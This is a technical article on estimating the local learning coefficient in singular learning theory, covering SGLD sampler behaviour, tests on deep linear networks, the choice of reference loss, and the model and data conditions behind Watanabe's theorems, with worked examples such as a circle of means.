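In the example of two basins separated by a distance of 1, the chain has to cross the barrier between them to reach the lower one. The expected waiting time grows roughly like the exponential of nβ times the barrier's height. At nβ = 8,686, a barrier only 0.005 above the loss at w* gives a factor of e^43, so the chain will stay in its own basin in any feasible run. If the coefficient there is 5 and γ has little effect on the estimate, the computed value is close to 5, while the average as defined is −3.7.

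The loss w1²w2⁴ has no barrier between (0, 1) and the degenerate line, since the path along w1 = 0 is flat. Distance keeps the chain from reaching the line. For deep linear networks of about a million parameters, Lau and colleagues use a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps. In such a run, a coordinate that the loss does not constrain spreads by only about √(5 × 10⁻⁸ × 50,000) = 0.05. The curved coordinate w1 reaches equilibrium within a few hundred steps, so the estimate settles near ½, the correct LLC at (0, 1). With γ = 1, the exact posterior average at the same nβ would be close to ¼, but the chain would need roughly 20 million steps to approach that value.

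In both examples, the estimate is better because the chain fails to equilibrate. This complicates the usual advice to run the sampler until the loss stops rising. A flat loss trace can mean that the chain has explored its own neighbourhood, and a much longer run could still drift away. But a short chain is not a reliable way to localize the estimate, because it also misses flat directions that belong to the neighbourhood of w*. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* warns that the sampler may freeze if the step size is too small, giving an estimate near zero. The same paper describes 200 to 1,000 draws per chain as typical, after 100 to 500 discarded steps.

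One also cannot justify the computed number as an approximation to what an endless run would give. Hitchcock and Hoogland review the existing convergence guarantees for SGLD. Most require the gradient of the log posterior to change at a bounded rate across the whole parameter space, and the others limit its growth similarly. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly and violates these conditions. Earlier work proved that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges for gradients of this kind. Random noise eventually moves the chain to a point where the gradient is so steep that the next step overshoots, and the overshoots then grow.

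Hitchcock and Hoogland conclude that theoretical work should shift from global to local sampling. They describe SGLD's success in measuring local geometry as an empirical fact that currently has no theoretical explanation. A theorem that covered actual practice would have to apply to chains that run long enough to explore the neighbourhood of w* but stop before they leave it.

### Tests on deep linear networks

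Without such a theorem, the main evidence for accuracy comes from networks whose learning coefficients are known. A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, with no activation functions between them. It can represent only linear functions, but its loss is highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for its learning coefficient in 2024. Furman and Lau used the formula to test the estimator, and Lau and colleagues report the experiments in detail.

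The experiments used randomly generated networks in six size classes. Each weight was drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each weight matrix then had a 50 per cent chance of being reduced to a random lower rank. The inputs were uniform between −10 and 10, and the labels were the network's own outputs without noise. All runs used γ = 1 and minibatches of 500, and the estimate used only the last tenth of each chain.

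| Parameters (order of magnitude) | Hidden layers | Layer widths | n | SGLD steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 10⁵ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 10⁵ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 10⁶ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 10⁶ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 10⁶ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 10⁶ | 50,000 | 54 |

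The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across all sizes, both at the true parameters and at parameters found by 50,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Lau and colleagues plot the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, for each size but give no summary statistics. The counts in the table exclude some runs in which the chain diverged. Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler once per size class rather than for each network, and they attribute the variation in its numerical stability to this.

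This is good evidence that a short SGLD chain can measure the coefficient of a very large, degenerate model. But the design removes several of the difficulties discussed above. With noise-free labels, the training loss at the true parameters is zero, its lowest possible value, so no basin can be lower, and the random term U_n disappears. Large inputs and unscaled weights probably also make the loss steep in most of the directions that it constrains, so a γ of 1 suppresses little. The recommended sampler settings came largely from experience with deep linear networks, so success on the same family is weaker evidence of how well they transfer to other models.

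The known values are also global coefficients, whereas the experiments estimate the local coefficient at one randomly chosen minimum. Lau and colleagues expected the two to be close but could not be certain.

The local and global learning coefficients can differ substantially in small cases. For example, when the product of two 2 × 2 matrices should be zero, the loss is proportional to |W2W1|². If W1 is zero and W2 is invertible, the loss grows quadratically in all four entries of W1, and the LLC is 2. If both matrices have rank one and their product is zero, small changes to the weights can alter the product in only three independent directions to first order. The LLC there is 3/2, which is also the global coefficient. Compared with the global coefficient, a perfect local estimate at the first point would look 33 per cent too high. The random networks in the tests often combine matrices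 of different ranks, so part of any plotted error could be a real difference between minima.

Hitchcock and Hoogland designed their benchmark to remove this ambiguity. It uses deep linear networks with layers of equal width and generates parameters with different, known local coefficients within the same model. They compared five stochastic-gradient samplers on models of up to about 100 million parameters. The best was a version of SGLD that adapts each parameter's step size to the recent size of its gradients, as the RMSProp optimizer does.

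No comparable test exists for large nonlinear networks. Furman and Lau say the estimator's accuracy there will remain an open question until mathematicians derive theoretical values to compare it with. Lau and colleagues therefore interpret only differences between ResNet18 estimates made under the same settings.

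## Choosing the reference loss

Watanabe's Theorem 4 measures the average loss against L_n(w0), the training loss at a minimizer w0 of the population loss. Outside synthetic experiments nobody knows w0, so in practice we subtract the loss at a parameter fitted to the same data. If training reaches ŵ, the exact minimizer of the training loss, this substitution raises the estimate by

β(nL_n(w0) − nL_n(ŵ)).

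The difference is never negative, because no parameter has a lower training loss than ŵ. For a fixed model on a compact parameter set, the bracket stays bounded as n grows while β shrinks like 1/log n, so the difference goes to zero. But it does so slowly, and the bracket can be large.

### Using the data twice

In a regular realizable model, replacing w0 with the fitted reference improves the estimate. The fitted reference gives d/2 almost exactly, as the comparison of WBIC with BIC showed, whereas w0 gives (d/2)(1 − 1/log n) on average. For 1,000 parameters and n = 10⁵, the average estimate with w0 is about 457 instead of 500, or 8.7 per cent too low, with a standard deviation of 2 across datasets.

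Separate data would make this bias worse. Suppose we fit w* to N samples and compute the whole estimate, including the reference loss, on n fresh ones. The fresh samples have their own minimizer, and n times the excess of w*'s loss over the minimizer's loss averages (d/2)(1 + n/N). When N = n, the estimate is too low by a fraction 2/log n, or 17 per cent at n = 10⁵. When N is much larger than n, w* behaves like w0 and the shortfall returns to 8.7 per cent.

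In singular models, by contrast, Watanabe notes that the gap nL_n(w0) − nL_n(ŵ) is much larger than d/2, and that replacing one loss with the other "is not appropriate in singular model evaluation". In the coordinates given by resolution of singularities, the excess training loss is u^(2k) − u^k ξ_n(u)/√n, where ξ_n is the sampling noise. Minimizing over u^k gives −ξ_n(u)²/(4n). A singular model has a whole set of population minimizers, and fitting can move along that set to where the noise is largest. The gap is therefore the maximum of a random function, and it grows with the variety of functions that the model can reach from the set.

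For an idealized example, take a network with one hidden unit, y = a·f_b(x) plus noise of variance one. The index b selects one of M uncorrelated features of unit variance, a is the amplitude, and the true function is zero. The excess population loss is a²/2 for every b, so λ = ½. On the training data, fitting the amplitude of feature b lowers n times the loss by z_b²/2, where z_b is a standard normal variable, and ŵ uses the feature with the largest value. At n = 10⁵, averaging over datasets and letting the sampler visit all the features gives:

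| Number of features M | λ̂ with reference w0 | λ̂ with reference ŵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 1.16 |

With one feature, the model is regular and ŵ is the better reference. With 10,000 features, using ŵ as the reference gives an estimate more than twice the true coefficient, because the average draw lacks ŵ's chance fit to the noise. Localization limits this error. If the Gaussian term keeps the sampler at the fitted feature, the estimate with reference ŵ is again ½.

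The theory applies less well to a network that can memorize its training set. Suppose label noise gives w0 a loss of 0.1, and training on 50,000 samples brings the training loss almost to zero. The estimates from the two references then differ by 4,621 × 0.1, or about 462. As long as the network can still memorize a larger dataset, the difference in total loss grows in proportion to n, and multiplying by β does not remove it. The estimate at ŵ still describes the training loss around the memorizing solution, but Watanabe's theorem no longer connects it to the population loss.

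Lau and colleagues acknowledged that fitting w* and estimating the LLC on the same data has a drawback, but they saw no adverse effect. Their evidence is that, in the deep linear networks, estimates were about as accurate at parameters found by SGD as at the true ones. However, the labels in those tests contained no noise, so L_n(w0) was the lowest possible loss and the gap was zero, whether the model was regular or singular. In linear regression with real noise variance s² and assumed variance σ², the average gap is (d/2)(s²/σ²), which is also zero when s = 0. The test shows that SGD came close enough to a minimum for the estimator to work, but it provides little evidence about noisy data.

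### When w* is not a minimum

Training often stops before it reaches ŵ. Suppose that the training loss along one direction is quadratic with curvature h, and that its minimum lies at a distance c from w*. The excess loss at w* is then Δ = ½hc². The localized tempered posterior is Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ), and its centre lies between w* and the minimum, at a distance γc/(nβh + γ) from the minimum. Averaging the loss over this Gaussian and subtracting the loss at w* gives

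λ̂ = ½ nβh/(nβh + γ) − nβΔ(1 − γ²/(nβh + γ)²).

The first term is the usual contribution of a quadratic direction. The second is nβ times the drop in loss as the sampler moves from w* towards the minimum. At nβ = 8,686, if the loss at w* is 0.001 above the minimum, the second term can subtract up to 8.7. With h = 1 and γ = 1, this excess changes the direction's contribution from 0.5 to −8.2. An excess of 0.00006 is enough to cancel the 0.5.

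A larger γ reduces the error only in flat directions. Raising γ from 1 to 100 leaves the subtraction at 8.69 for h = 1, but reduces it from 1.33 to 0.015 for h = 10⁻⁵, because the stronger Gaussian stops the sampler from reaching the minimum. Lau and colleagues list a larger γ among the remedies for negative estimates, but in a steep direction γ would have to exceed nβh to remove much of the error, and it would then also remove most of the direction's contribution to the estimate. Further training is a better remedy because it reduces Δ.

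A negative estimate shows that the sampler spent much of its time at losses below L_n(w*), but this can also happen when the estimate is positive. If the exact coefficient is 500, an excess of 0.001 in L_n(w*) lowers the estimate to about 491, a change too small to notice. If the coefficient is 10, the same excess lowers the estimate to 1.3, which wrongly suggests a highly degenerate network. Comparing the loss trace with its starting value can reveal the problem, because the full-dataset loss cannot fall below that value if w* is a true minimum.

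Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent ResNet18 estimates by hand. They say these cases were rare and that removing them only widened the error bars. However, discarding negative estimates does not remove runs in which the subtraction lowered the estimate but did not exceed the coefficient.

In their experiments with weight penalties, training minimized the cross-entropy plus α|w|², while the sampler used the cross-entropy alone. At a minimum w* of the penalized loss, the gradient of the cross-entropy is −2αw*, so the sampler can reduce the cross-entropy below its value at w* by enlarging the weights. A stronger penalty may increase this slope and lower the estimate. This could partly explain the lower LLC they found under stronger penalties, in addition to the effect of weight size on localization.

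### Checkpoints during training

Researchers often estimate the LLC at a series of checkpoints to see how a network develops. Early checkpoints are rarely near a minimum, so the amount subtracted from the estimate changes during training. If the coefficient is 10 throughout and the excess loss falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the estimate at nβ = 8,686 rises from 1.3 to 9.1. The network would appear to have become more complex, although only its excess loss had changed.

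*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* warns about this effect in its own results. The paper reports LLC estimates taken every 10,000 training steps for networks learning to solve a heat equation. It attributes the small early estimates to chains that found losses below the checkpoint's. Later estimates settled near 9.5 for every batch size and learning rate tried.

The same paper shows how the scale of the loss affects the problem. Its loss is the squared error in the equation divided by 2σ², where the user sets the assumed noise level σ. The estimates were stable with σ = 1 but often negative with σ = 0.01. With 256 evaluation points, nβ is 46, so the squared error is multiplied by 23 when σ = 1 and by about 231,000 when σ = 0.01. One trained network had a squared error of 1.85 × 10⁻⁵. If the error at the evaluation points was similar, the excess could lower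 the estimate by at most 0.0004 with σ = 1 but by up to 4.3 with σ = 0.01, and by more at checkpoints with higher loss. The evaluation points were also separate from the training batches, so even a perfectly trained network would not have been at the exact minimum of the sampler's loss.

Choosing another reference loss replaces one error with another. For networks trained on MNIST, Cai computed the estimate with three references: the checkpoint's own loss, the lowest loss on the sampled path, and the final checkpoint's loss. The three estimates use the same average loss and differ only in the reference. With the final checkpoint's loss as the reference, the estimate at an early checkpoint includes the entire fall in loss over the rest of training, which has nothing to do with the geometry around the early checkpoint. At nβ = 8,686, a remaining fall of 0.1 makes the estimate about 869 higher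 than it would be with the checkpoint's own loss.

Using the lowest loss on the path as the reference guarantees a positive estimate, but that loss can be well above the loss at the minimum, which makes the estimate too low. In a model with λ = 500, nβ times the excess loss of a draw averages 500 with a standard deviation of 22. Among 1,000 independent draws, the lowest would typically be around 430, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of about 70 instead of 500. Minibatch noise pushes the estimate up, since the lowest noisy loss is usually below the true loss at that point.

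### Averages at two temperatures

The reference loss drops out if we subtract two averages instead. In Theorem 4, the average of nL_n(w) is nL_n(w0) + λ/β to leading order, and only the second term depends on the temperature. Watanabe's Corollary 3 therefore estimates the coefficient by

(E_β1[nL_n(w)] − E_β2[nL_n(w)]) / (1/β1 − 1/β2),

where β1 and β2 are two different constants divided by log n. This converges to λ in probability as n grows. It also reduces the random error that comes from the dataset. If β2 = rβ1, the leading error is 1/(1 + 1/√r) times that of the one-temperature estimate at β1, or 0.55 times for r = 1.5.

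In a regular model the formula gives d/2, as the fitted reference does. In the example with 100 features, it gives 0.51 at r = 1.5, compared with 0.45 from w0 and 0.79 from ŵ. Watanabe applied it to the reduced-rank regressions with 500 samples. For the correct rank, the estimate averaged 13.44, close to the true 13.5. Subtracting nL_n(w0) in the same experiment gives 11.4. The estimates were low for ranks 4 and 6, at 14.69 and 16.53 instead of 15 and 17. Both models have multiplicity 2, and Watanabe attributes part of the error to the log log n term.

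The main drawback is sampling noise. When the two temperatures are close, so are the two averages, and dividing their difference by a small number magnifies the errors. If nβ times the excess loss follows the gamma distribution of the noise-free theory, each run needs (r² + 1)/(r − 1)² times as many draws as a single run with a known reference. Takio and Suzuki measured the effect of the temperature ratio on a mixture of two Poisson distributions, using 750 samples and a model whose learning coefficient λ is 0.75. The table lists their results alongside the theoretical number of draws.

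| β2/β1 | Draws per run, relative to a known reference | Mean estimate | Variance across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13 | 0.777 | 0.0530 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.773 | 0.0113 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.773 | 0.0075 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.808 | 0.0072 |

A wider gap reduces the variance, but the largest gap, with β2 = 1,000/log n, increases the bias. The second posterior is then so concentrated that its average is practically nL_n(ŵ), so the formula amounts to using the fitted reference and has the same upward bias. Imai tested a much narrower gap, with a ratio of 1.1, on a mixture of two normal distributions. At n = 1,000 the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.89 around a true value of 0.75, and some were negative.

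Watanabe avoided a second run by reweighting the draws from the first, weighting each by exp(−(β2 − β1)nL_n(w)). This works only for small models, so a large network needs two separate runs. Under the same gamma distribution with r = 1.5, reweighting reduces the effective sample size to about 0.89^λ of the original number of draws. That fraction is about a fifth for λ = 13.5 and less than one in 100,000 for λ = 100.

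Applying the formula locally, with the same γ and w* in both runs, corrects the estimate in the quadratic example above. For h = 1, γ = 1 and an excess of 0.001, it gives 0.5 instead of −8.2, because it describes the minimum that the sampler moves to, whatever the starting point. However, the Gaussian term has a stronger effect than in the one-temperature estimate. At the threshold curvature γ/(nβ1), a direction contributes 0.15 when r = 1.5, instead of ¼.

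The formula cannot give a meaningful LLC where there is no minimum nearby. On a slope with constant gradient g, it returns n²β1β2|g|²/γ, which is positive and can be large even though the loss has no curvature. Imai's variance-based estimator, the limit of the formula as the two temperatures approach each other, has the same problem. It is also sensitive to minibatch noise, which made up 77.5 per cent of the raw variance after 40 passes in Cai's experiments.

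Another option is to keep a single temperature for the average and use a more stable reference. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, note that the maximum-likelihood parameter ŵ may not exist in a singular model, and that the gap between w0 and ŵ may be unbounded if the parameter space is not compact. They replace L_n(ŵ) with the empirical loss of the Bayesian prediction, which averages the model's probabilities over the ordinary posterior before taking the logarithm. Takio and Suzuki used this loss as the reference for estimating λ. On the Poisson mixture, their estimates averaged 0.758 with a variance of 0.0043, the lowest of the methods they compared. The method still needs posterior draws at both β = 1 and β = 1/log n, and the probability that each draw assigns to every data point.

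## Checking the assumptions about model and data

The theorems behind λ̂ hold only under Watanabe's conditions on the samples, parameters, prior and model, whichever reference loss one subtracts. A trained network meets most of these conditions or violates them with little effect. The important exception is relatively finite variance, which connects the noisy training loss to the population loss and is hard to verify on real data.

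### What each condition is for

| Condition | Purpose | In a ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| The samples are independent draws from q | Makes the noise in L_n shrink like 1/√n | Depends on the dataset |
| The parameter set is compact | Bounds the noise over all parameters at once | Fails unless one restricts the weights |
| The log-likelihood ratio is analytic in w | Gives the volume law, through resolution of singularities | Fails where a unit switches on or off |
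| The prior is smooth, and positive at the optimum | Keeps the prior from changing the exponent | Holds for the Gaussian term |
| An optimum lies in the interior | Keeps the boundary from changing the exponent | Holds at the centre of a ball |
| Relatively finite variance | Keeps the noise small wherever the excess loss is small | Unknown for real data |

Duplicated data shows why independence matters. Suppose 10,000 independent samples each appear ten times, so n = 100,000. The training loss is the same function as for the 10,000 samples alone, but nβ is now 8,686. The sampler therefore explores the tempered posterior of 10,000 samples at an inverse temperature of 0.87. Watanabe's proof treats the noise as a small perturbation, which requires an inverse temperature close to zero. Augmented images and overlapping windows of text cause a milder version of the same problem. Shuffling does not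 help, because it leaves the duplicates in place.

The parameter space is assumed to be compact partly for convenience. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) notes that this assumption can be dropped when the optimal parameters all lie in a bounded region, because parameters far away then contribute exponentially little. Networks with rescaling symmetries have no such region. For example, if the true function of the linear network y = w1w2x is y = x, the optimal parameters form a hyperbola that extends to infinity. Localization addresses this in practice, although its convergence is still a conjecture.

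An optimum on the boundary can raise the coefficient above d/2. If the data have mean −1 and unit variance, and the model allows only means a ≥ 0, the best choice is a = 0 and the excess loss is a + a²/2. For small ε, the volume of parameters with excess loss below ε is roughly proportional to ε, so λ is 1, whereas d/2 is ½ for this one-parameter model. A prior that vanishes at the optimum can also raise the coefficient. For the loss w², a prior density proportional to |w| raises it from ½ to 1.

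Watanabe also requires the log-likelihood ratio to have a finite sixth moment, so that the central limit theorem applies to the noise as a function of w. Cross-entropy with bounded inputs and weights satisfies this, but squared error may not if the label noise is heavy-tailed.

### ReLU networks

A smooth function need not follow a volume law. For example, the function exp(−1/w²), set to zero at w = 0, has derivatives of every order, but the interval where it is at most ε has length 2/√(log(1/ε)), which shrinks more slowly than any power of ε. Analyticity rules out such functions. Networks with tanh, sigmoid or GELU activations are analytic in their weights, but ReLU networks are not, because they have kinks.

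The population loss averages over inputs, which smooths the kinks. Take the one-parameter model y = max(0, x − b) plus unit noise, with x uniform between −1 and 1 and a true value of b = 0. The excess population loss is

b²/4 − b³/6 for b between 0 and 1, and b²/4 − b³/12 for b between −1 and 0.

The third derivative jumps at zero, so the loss violates the analyticity assumption there. But the leading term is quadratic on both sides, so in this example the violation leaves the volume exponent at ½, as in any regular one-parameter model.

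There is less theory for deep ReLU networks. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) states that the conventional theory does not apply to them and instead proves that the average free energy is at most nS + λ_ReLU log n + C. This bound limits how fast the free energy can grow, but it does not show that an LLC estimate converges to a particular number.

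Even when the loss is analytic, some results apply only to the population loss. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove, without assuming realizability, that the rank of the Hessian at a local minimum is at most 2λ(w*). But an estimate uses the training loss, so its justification also depends on the noise.

### Realizability and relatively finite variance

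Let w0 be a minimizer of the population loss, and write f(x, w) = log[p(x|w0)/p(x|w)] for the excess loss of w on a single sample. The mean of f under the true distribution is the excess population loss. Relatively finite variance requires a constant c > 0 such that

E[f] ≥ c E[f²]

for every w whose excess population loss is small. Over n samples, the total excess loss has mean nE[f] and standard deviation at most √(nE[f²]). Under the condition, this standard deviation is at most √(nE[f]/c), so where the expected total is 1, the noise is at most 1/√c. Without the condition, the noise can be much larger than the expected total, and more data may not help.

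Realizability is sufficient. If the true distribution is p(x|w0), then E[exp(−f)] = 1, because p(x|w) = p(x|w0) exp(−f) and probabilities integrate to one. Hence

E[f] = E[f + exp(−f) − 1],

and for small f the expression in brackets is about f²/2. Close to the optimum, the mean is therefore about half the mean square.

The condition also holds if the model is regular for the true distribution, meaning that the population loss has a unique minimizer with a positive definite Hessian. Near that minimizer, f is roughly linear in the displacement, so E[f²] grows at most quadratically, while E[f] grows at least quadratically because the Hessian is positive definite.

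If the truth is unrealizable and the model is singular for it, the condition may hold or fail. *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) gives a criterion for this case. Let p0 be the best distribution in the model. The problem is renormalizable if the excess population loss is at least a positive constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p0 to p(x|w), for all w at which that divergence is small. Renormalizability implies the inequality between E[f] and E[f²].

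Many kinds of degeneracy pass this test. One example is the linear network y = w1w2x, fitted to data from y = x² plus noise, with x uniform between −1 and 1. The truth is unrealizable and the excess loss, w1²w2²/6, is singular. The condition still holds, because both the loss and the distribution depend only on the product v = w1w2, and near v = 0 the mean of f is about 0.35 times its mean square. Idle parameters and rescaling symmetries are also harmless, because moving along them leaves the distribution, and therefore the loss on every sample, unchanged. The condition fails only when the distribution changes while the population loss stays the same or rises too slowly.

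### A line fitted to a parabola

Now fit the line y = a + bx, with unit noise, to the same data. No line reproduces the parabola, so the truth is unrealizable. The best line is y = 1/3, and the excess population loss is

½(a − 1/3)² + b²/6.

This has one minimum, with positive curvature in both directions, so λ = d/2 = 1. Watanabe proves that λ = d/2 and m = 1 whenever the model is regular for the true distribution and the other conditions hold, even if the true distribution is unrealizable. The variance condition holds here with a constant of about 0.44 near the optimum.

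A poor fit makes the choice of reference loss matter more at finite n. Suppose the true curve is 10x² instead of x², with no localization and exact averaging. Using the fitted line as the reference still gives λ̂ = 1, but using the population minimizer gives an average λ̂ of −0.08 at n = 10⁵. The estimate is lower because n times the gap between L_n(w0) and L_n(ŵ) averages 12.4, instead of the realizable value d/2 = 1. The expected value of n times the gap is ½ tr(IJ⁻¹), where I is the mean outer product of the log-likelihood gradients at w0 and J is the Hessian. Watanabe gives the same expression for the singular fluctuation ν in the regular unrealizable case.

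### A circle around the data

Relatively finite variance fails completely in the following one-parameter model. Let the data come from N(0, I), the standard normal distribution in the plane, and let the model be N((cos θ, sin θ), I). The model's mean lies on the unit circle, where every point is equally far from the true mean, so the population loss is log 2π + 3/2 for every θ. Every parameter therefore has a loss within ε of the minimum, however small ε is, and the volume exponent is 0.

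The training loss is not flat. Let R and φ be the polar coordinates of √n times the sample mean. Expanding the squared distances gives

nL_n(θ) = constant − √n R cos(θ − φ).

This is a well with its bottom at θ = φ, the point of the circle nearest the sample mean. R averages 1.25 whatever n is, so the depth of the well grows like √n. With a uniform prior on the circle, the tempered posterior is proportional to exp(κ cos(θ − φ)), where κ = β√n R. The estimate at the bottom is

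λ̂ = κ(1 − I1(κ)/I0(κ)),

where I0 and I1 are modified Bessel functions of the first kind. At β = 1/log n, κ goes to infinity and λ̂ tends to ½. The table takes R = 1.25.

| n | Height of the well, top to bottom, in nL_n | λ̂ at the bottom | λ̂ a quarter-turn away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 79 | 0.53 | −5.2 |
| 10⁵ | 791 | 0.50 | −34 |
| 10⁷ | 7,906 | 0.50 | −245 |

Training the model and estimating the local learning coefficient at the fitted parameter gives a stable, plausible value of 0.50. This value correctly describes the curvature of the training loss, but the minimum there comes entirely from sampling noise, and another dataset would put it at an unrelated angle.

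The condition requires the mean of the log-likelihood ratio f to be at least c times its mean square, for some positive c. For two points u0 and u on the circle, separated by an angle Δ, f(x) = x · (u0 − u). The mean of f is 0 because the data have mean 0, but its mean square is 2(1 − cos Δ), which is positive unless Δ = 0. The condition therefore fails for any two distinct points on the circle.

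The free energy gives a third number. It is

F_n = constant − log I0(√n R) ≈ constant − √n R + ¼ log n,

up to terms that stay bounded in probability, where the constant is the one in nL_n(θ). Measured from the bottom of the well, the coefficient of log n is ¼, compared with 0 from the volume and ½ from the estimate. The last two differ because the curvature of the tempered loss is β√n R at the bottom. The posterior's width therefore shrinks like β^(−1/2) but only like n^(−1/4). The estimator responds to the change with β, while the free energy reflects the change with n. Under Watanabe's conditions, the two coefficients agree.

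The population loss is exactly flat around the circle only by coincidence. If the true mean is (0.001, 0), the loss has a single minimum and λ is ½. But the variance condition then holds only with c ≈ 0.0005, and noise dominates the shape of the training loss until n is well above a million. The condition can therefore formally hold with a c so small that the theory is irrelevant at realistic sample sizes.

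### Essential uniqueness

Essential uniqueness requires all optimal parameters to give the same distribution, which they don't on the circle. Lau and colleagues list it as the first part of relatively finite variance, and Jin calls it weak identification. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) points out that essential uniqueness follows from the inequality. At any optimal w the mean of f is zero, so the inequality forces its mean square to be zero too. Then p(x|w) and p(x|w0) are equal for almost every x that the true distribution produces.

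Essential uniqueness is not enough by itself. Watanabe keeps the data from N(0, I) but replaces the circle of means with the curve (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). Each mean's squared distance from the origin is 1 + a⁴, so a = 0 is the only optimum, and the excess population loss, which is the mean of f, is a⁴/2. Near the optimum, the model's distribution changes in proportion to a, and the mean square of f is about a². The ratio of the mean to the mean square is therefore about a²/2, which goes to zero as a does.

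In this example the volume exponent is ¼. Noise moves the training minimum to a distance of order n^(−1/6) from zero. The training loss is quadratic around that minimum, so the estimate at the fitted parameter tends to ½, twice the LLC. If the first coordinate of the sample mean is one standard error from zero and the second is zero, the estimate at n = 10⁵ is about 0.57. Watanabe finds that the quantities describing how fast a Bayesian learner improves change at the rate n^(−2/3) rather than the usual 1/n.

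Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, treat a finite number of equally good distributions. The training losses at these optima differ by chance, and n times the difference is of order √n. The posterior favours whichever optimum happens to fit the sample best, so the average free energy becomes

E[F_n] = nL(w0) − μ√n + λ̄ log n − (m̄ − 1) log log n + O(1).

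Here μ is the expected maximum of a set of correlated Gaussian variables, one for each optimum. The coefficients λ̄ and m̄ are averages over the optima, weighted by the probability that each one has the lowest training loss.

Their example fits a single sigmoid, σ(ax + b), to a symmetric trapezoid-shaped function. A rising sigmoid and its falling mirror image fit equally well, with optima at (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71). The loss is regular at both optima, with λ = 1. In simulations with 100 to 600 samples, the free energy differed from the formula by a roughly constant amount, which is consistent with the O(1) term.

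The local theory can handle these two optima because a small ball around one excludes the other, but it cannot handle the circle, where every neighbourhood of an optimum contains infinitely many optimal distributions. The formula for finitely many optima does not extend to the circle either. The term −μ√n remains, with μ = 1.25, but averaging the volume exponents would give a log n coefficient of 0 instead of ¼. Nagayasu and Watanabe leave the behaviour of WBIC without essential uniqueness to future work. Jin extends the result on where the posterior concentrates to cases with several best-fitting distributions, but that result does not cover the accuracy of λ̂.

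The variance condition also holds, with c = 1/M, if every sample's excess loss f lies between 0 and M, because then f² ≤ Mf. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* assumes non-negative regret for every reachable trajectory. At a local minimum that is not global, it instead assumes an analogue of relatively finite variance. The noise-free labels in the deep linear network tests also make every excess loss non-negative, so those tests do not cover cases where the condition is in doubt.

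### What one can check on real data

Realizability holds by construction when a target network generates the labels, as in Lau and colleagues' experiments with deep linear networks. For real data, which they use for their ResNet18 and language-model estimates, they say it is "unclear how reasonable it is to assume that relative finite variance holds". They add that the standard assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for many results, so an unverified condition does not make an estimate wrong.

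In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, Watanabe (2024) notes that statisticians assume all models are wrong. A neural network trained on photographs or text is also singular, so neither of the two easy guarantees applies.

One useful experiment keeps the inputs and replaces each real label with one drawn from the trained network's predicted probabilities. Taking the most probable label instead would not work, because those labels follow a different distribution. With the sampled labels, the network at the trained parameter w* matches the true distribution exactly, so L_n(w*) is the loss at a known population minimizer. Repeating the draw shows how much λ̂ varies with the data when the variance condition holds. Any comparison with the estimate on real labels has to allow for the fact that w* was fitted to those labels but is a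 population minimizer for the synthetic ones.

The two estimates can agree closely even when the condition fails for the real labels. On the circle, synthetic data from the fitted model have mean (cos φ, sin φ), and the excess population loss becomes 1 − cos(θ − φ), so the problem is regular with λ = ½. The estimates on the original and synthetic data are both close to ½, but the coefficient for the original distribution is 0.

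Fresh samples from the real distribution can expose this failure. The test is to draw parameters from the localized tempered posterior, compute the change in loss from w* on each fresh sample, and compare the mean change with the mean squared change. Averaging over many draws reduces the effect of any slope that the loss on the fresh samples has at w*. If the model is realizable and the changes are small, the mean should be about half the mean square. On the circle with n = 10⁵, a typical draw has a mean square of 0.029, so the mean would be about 0.015 if the model were realizable. The true mean is zero, and 10,000 fresh samples would measure it with a standard error of about 0.0017. Training samples cannot be used instead, because w* is a local minimum of the training loss and the mean change on them is therefore positive by construction.

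If the mean on fresh data is clearly negative, w* is probably not near a minimum of the population loss. This can happen when a network has memorized its training labels, and it undermines the estimate whether or not the variance condition holds. A positive ratio of mean to mean square is some evidence for the variance condition, but only at the distances from w* that the sampler explored. On Watanabe's curve, the ratio is positive away from the optimum but tends to zero as the parameter approaches it. Repeating the comparison at larger values of nβ, which keep the draws closer to w*, would show whether the ratio levels off or keeps falling.

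## Choosing the temperature and deciding what n means

For a given training loss, λ̂ depends on n and β only through their product, nβ. This product multiplies the loss in the localized tempered posterior and the average rise in loss in the formula for λ̂, so doubling n in the code and halving β leaves the estimate unchanged.

### The loss scale

The product nβ sets a loss scale of 1/(nβ). If two parameters are equally far from w* and their losses differ by much less than 1/(nβ), the posterior gives them nearly the same density. If one parameter's loss is higher by 5/(nβ), its density is lower by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. For n = 10⁵ and β = 1/log n, nβ is 8,686 and the scale is about 0.0001. For nβ = 10, the scale is 0.1.

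In a model with many parameters, the total rise in loss can be much larger than 1/(nβ), but 1/(nβ) is still the resolution along any one direction.

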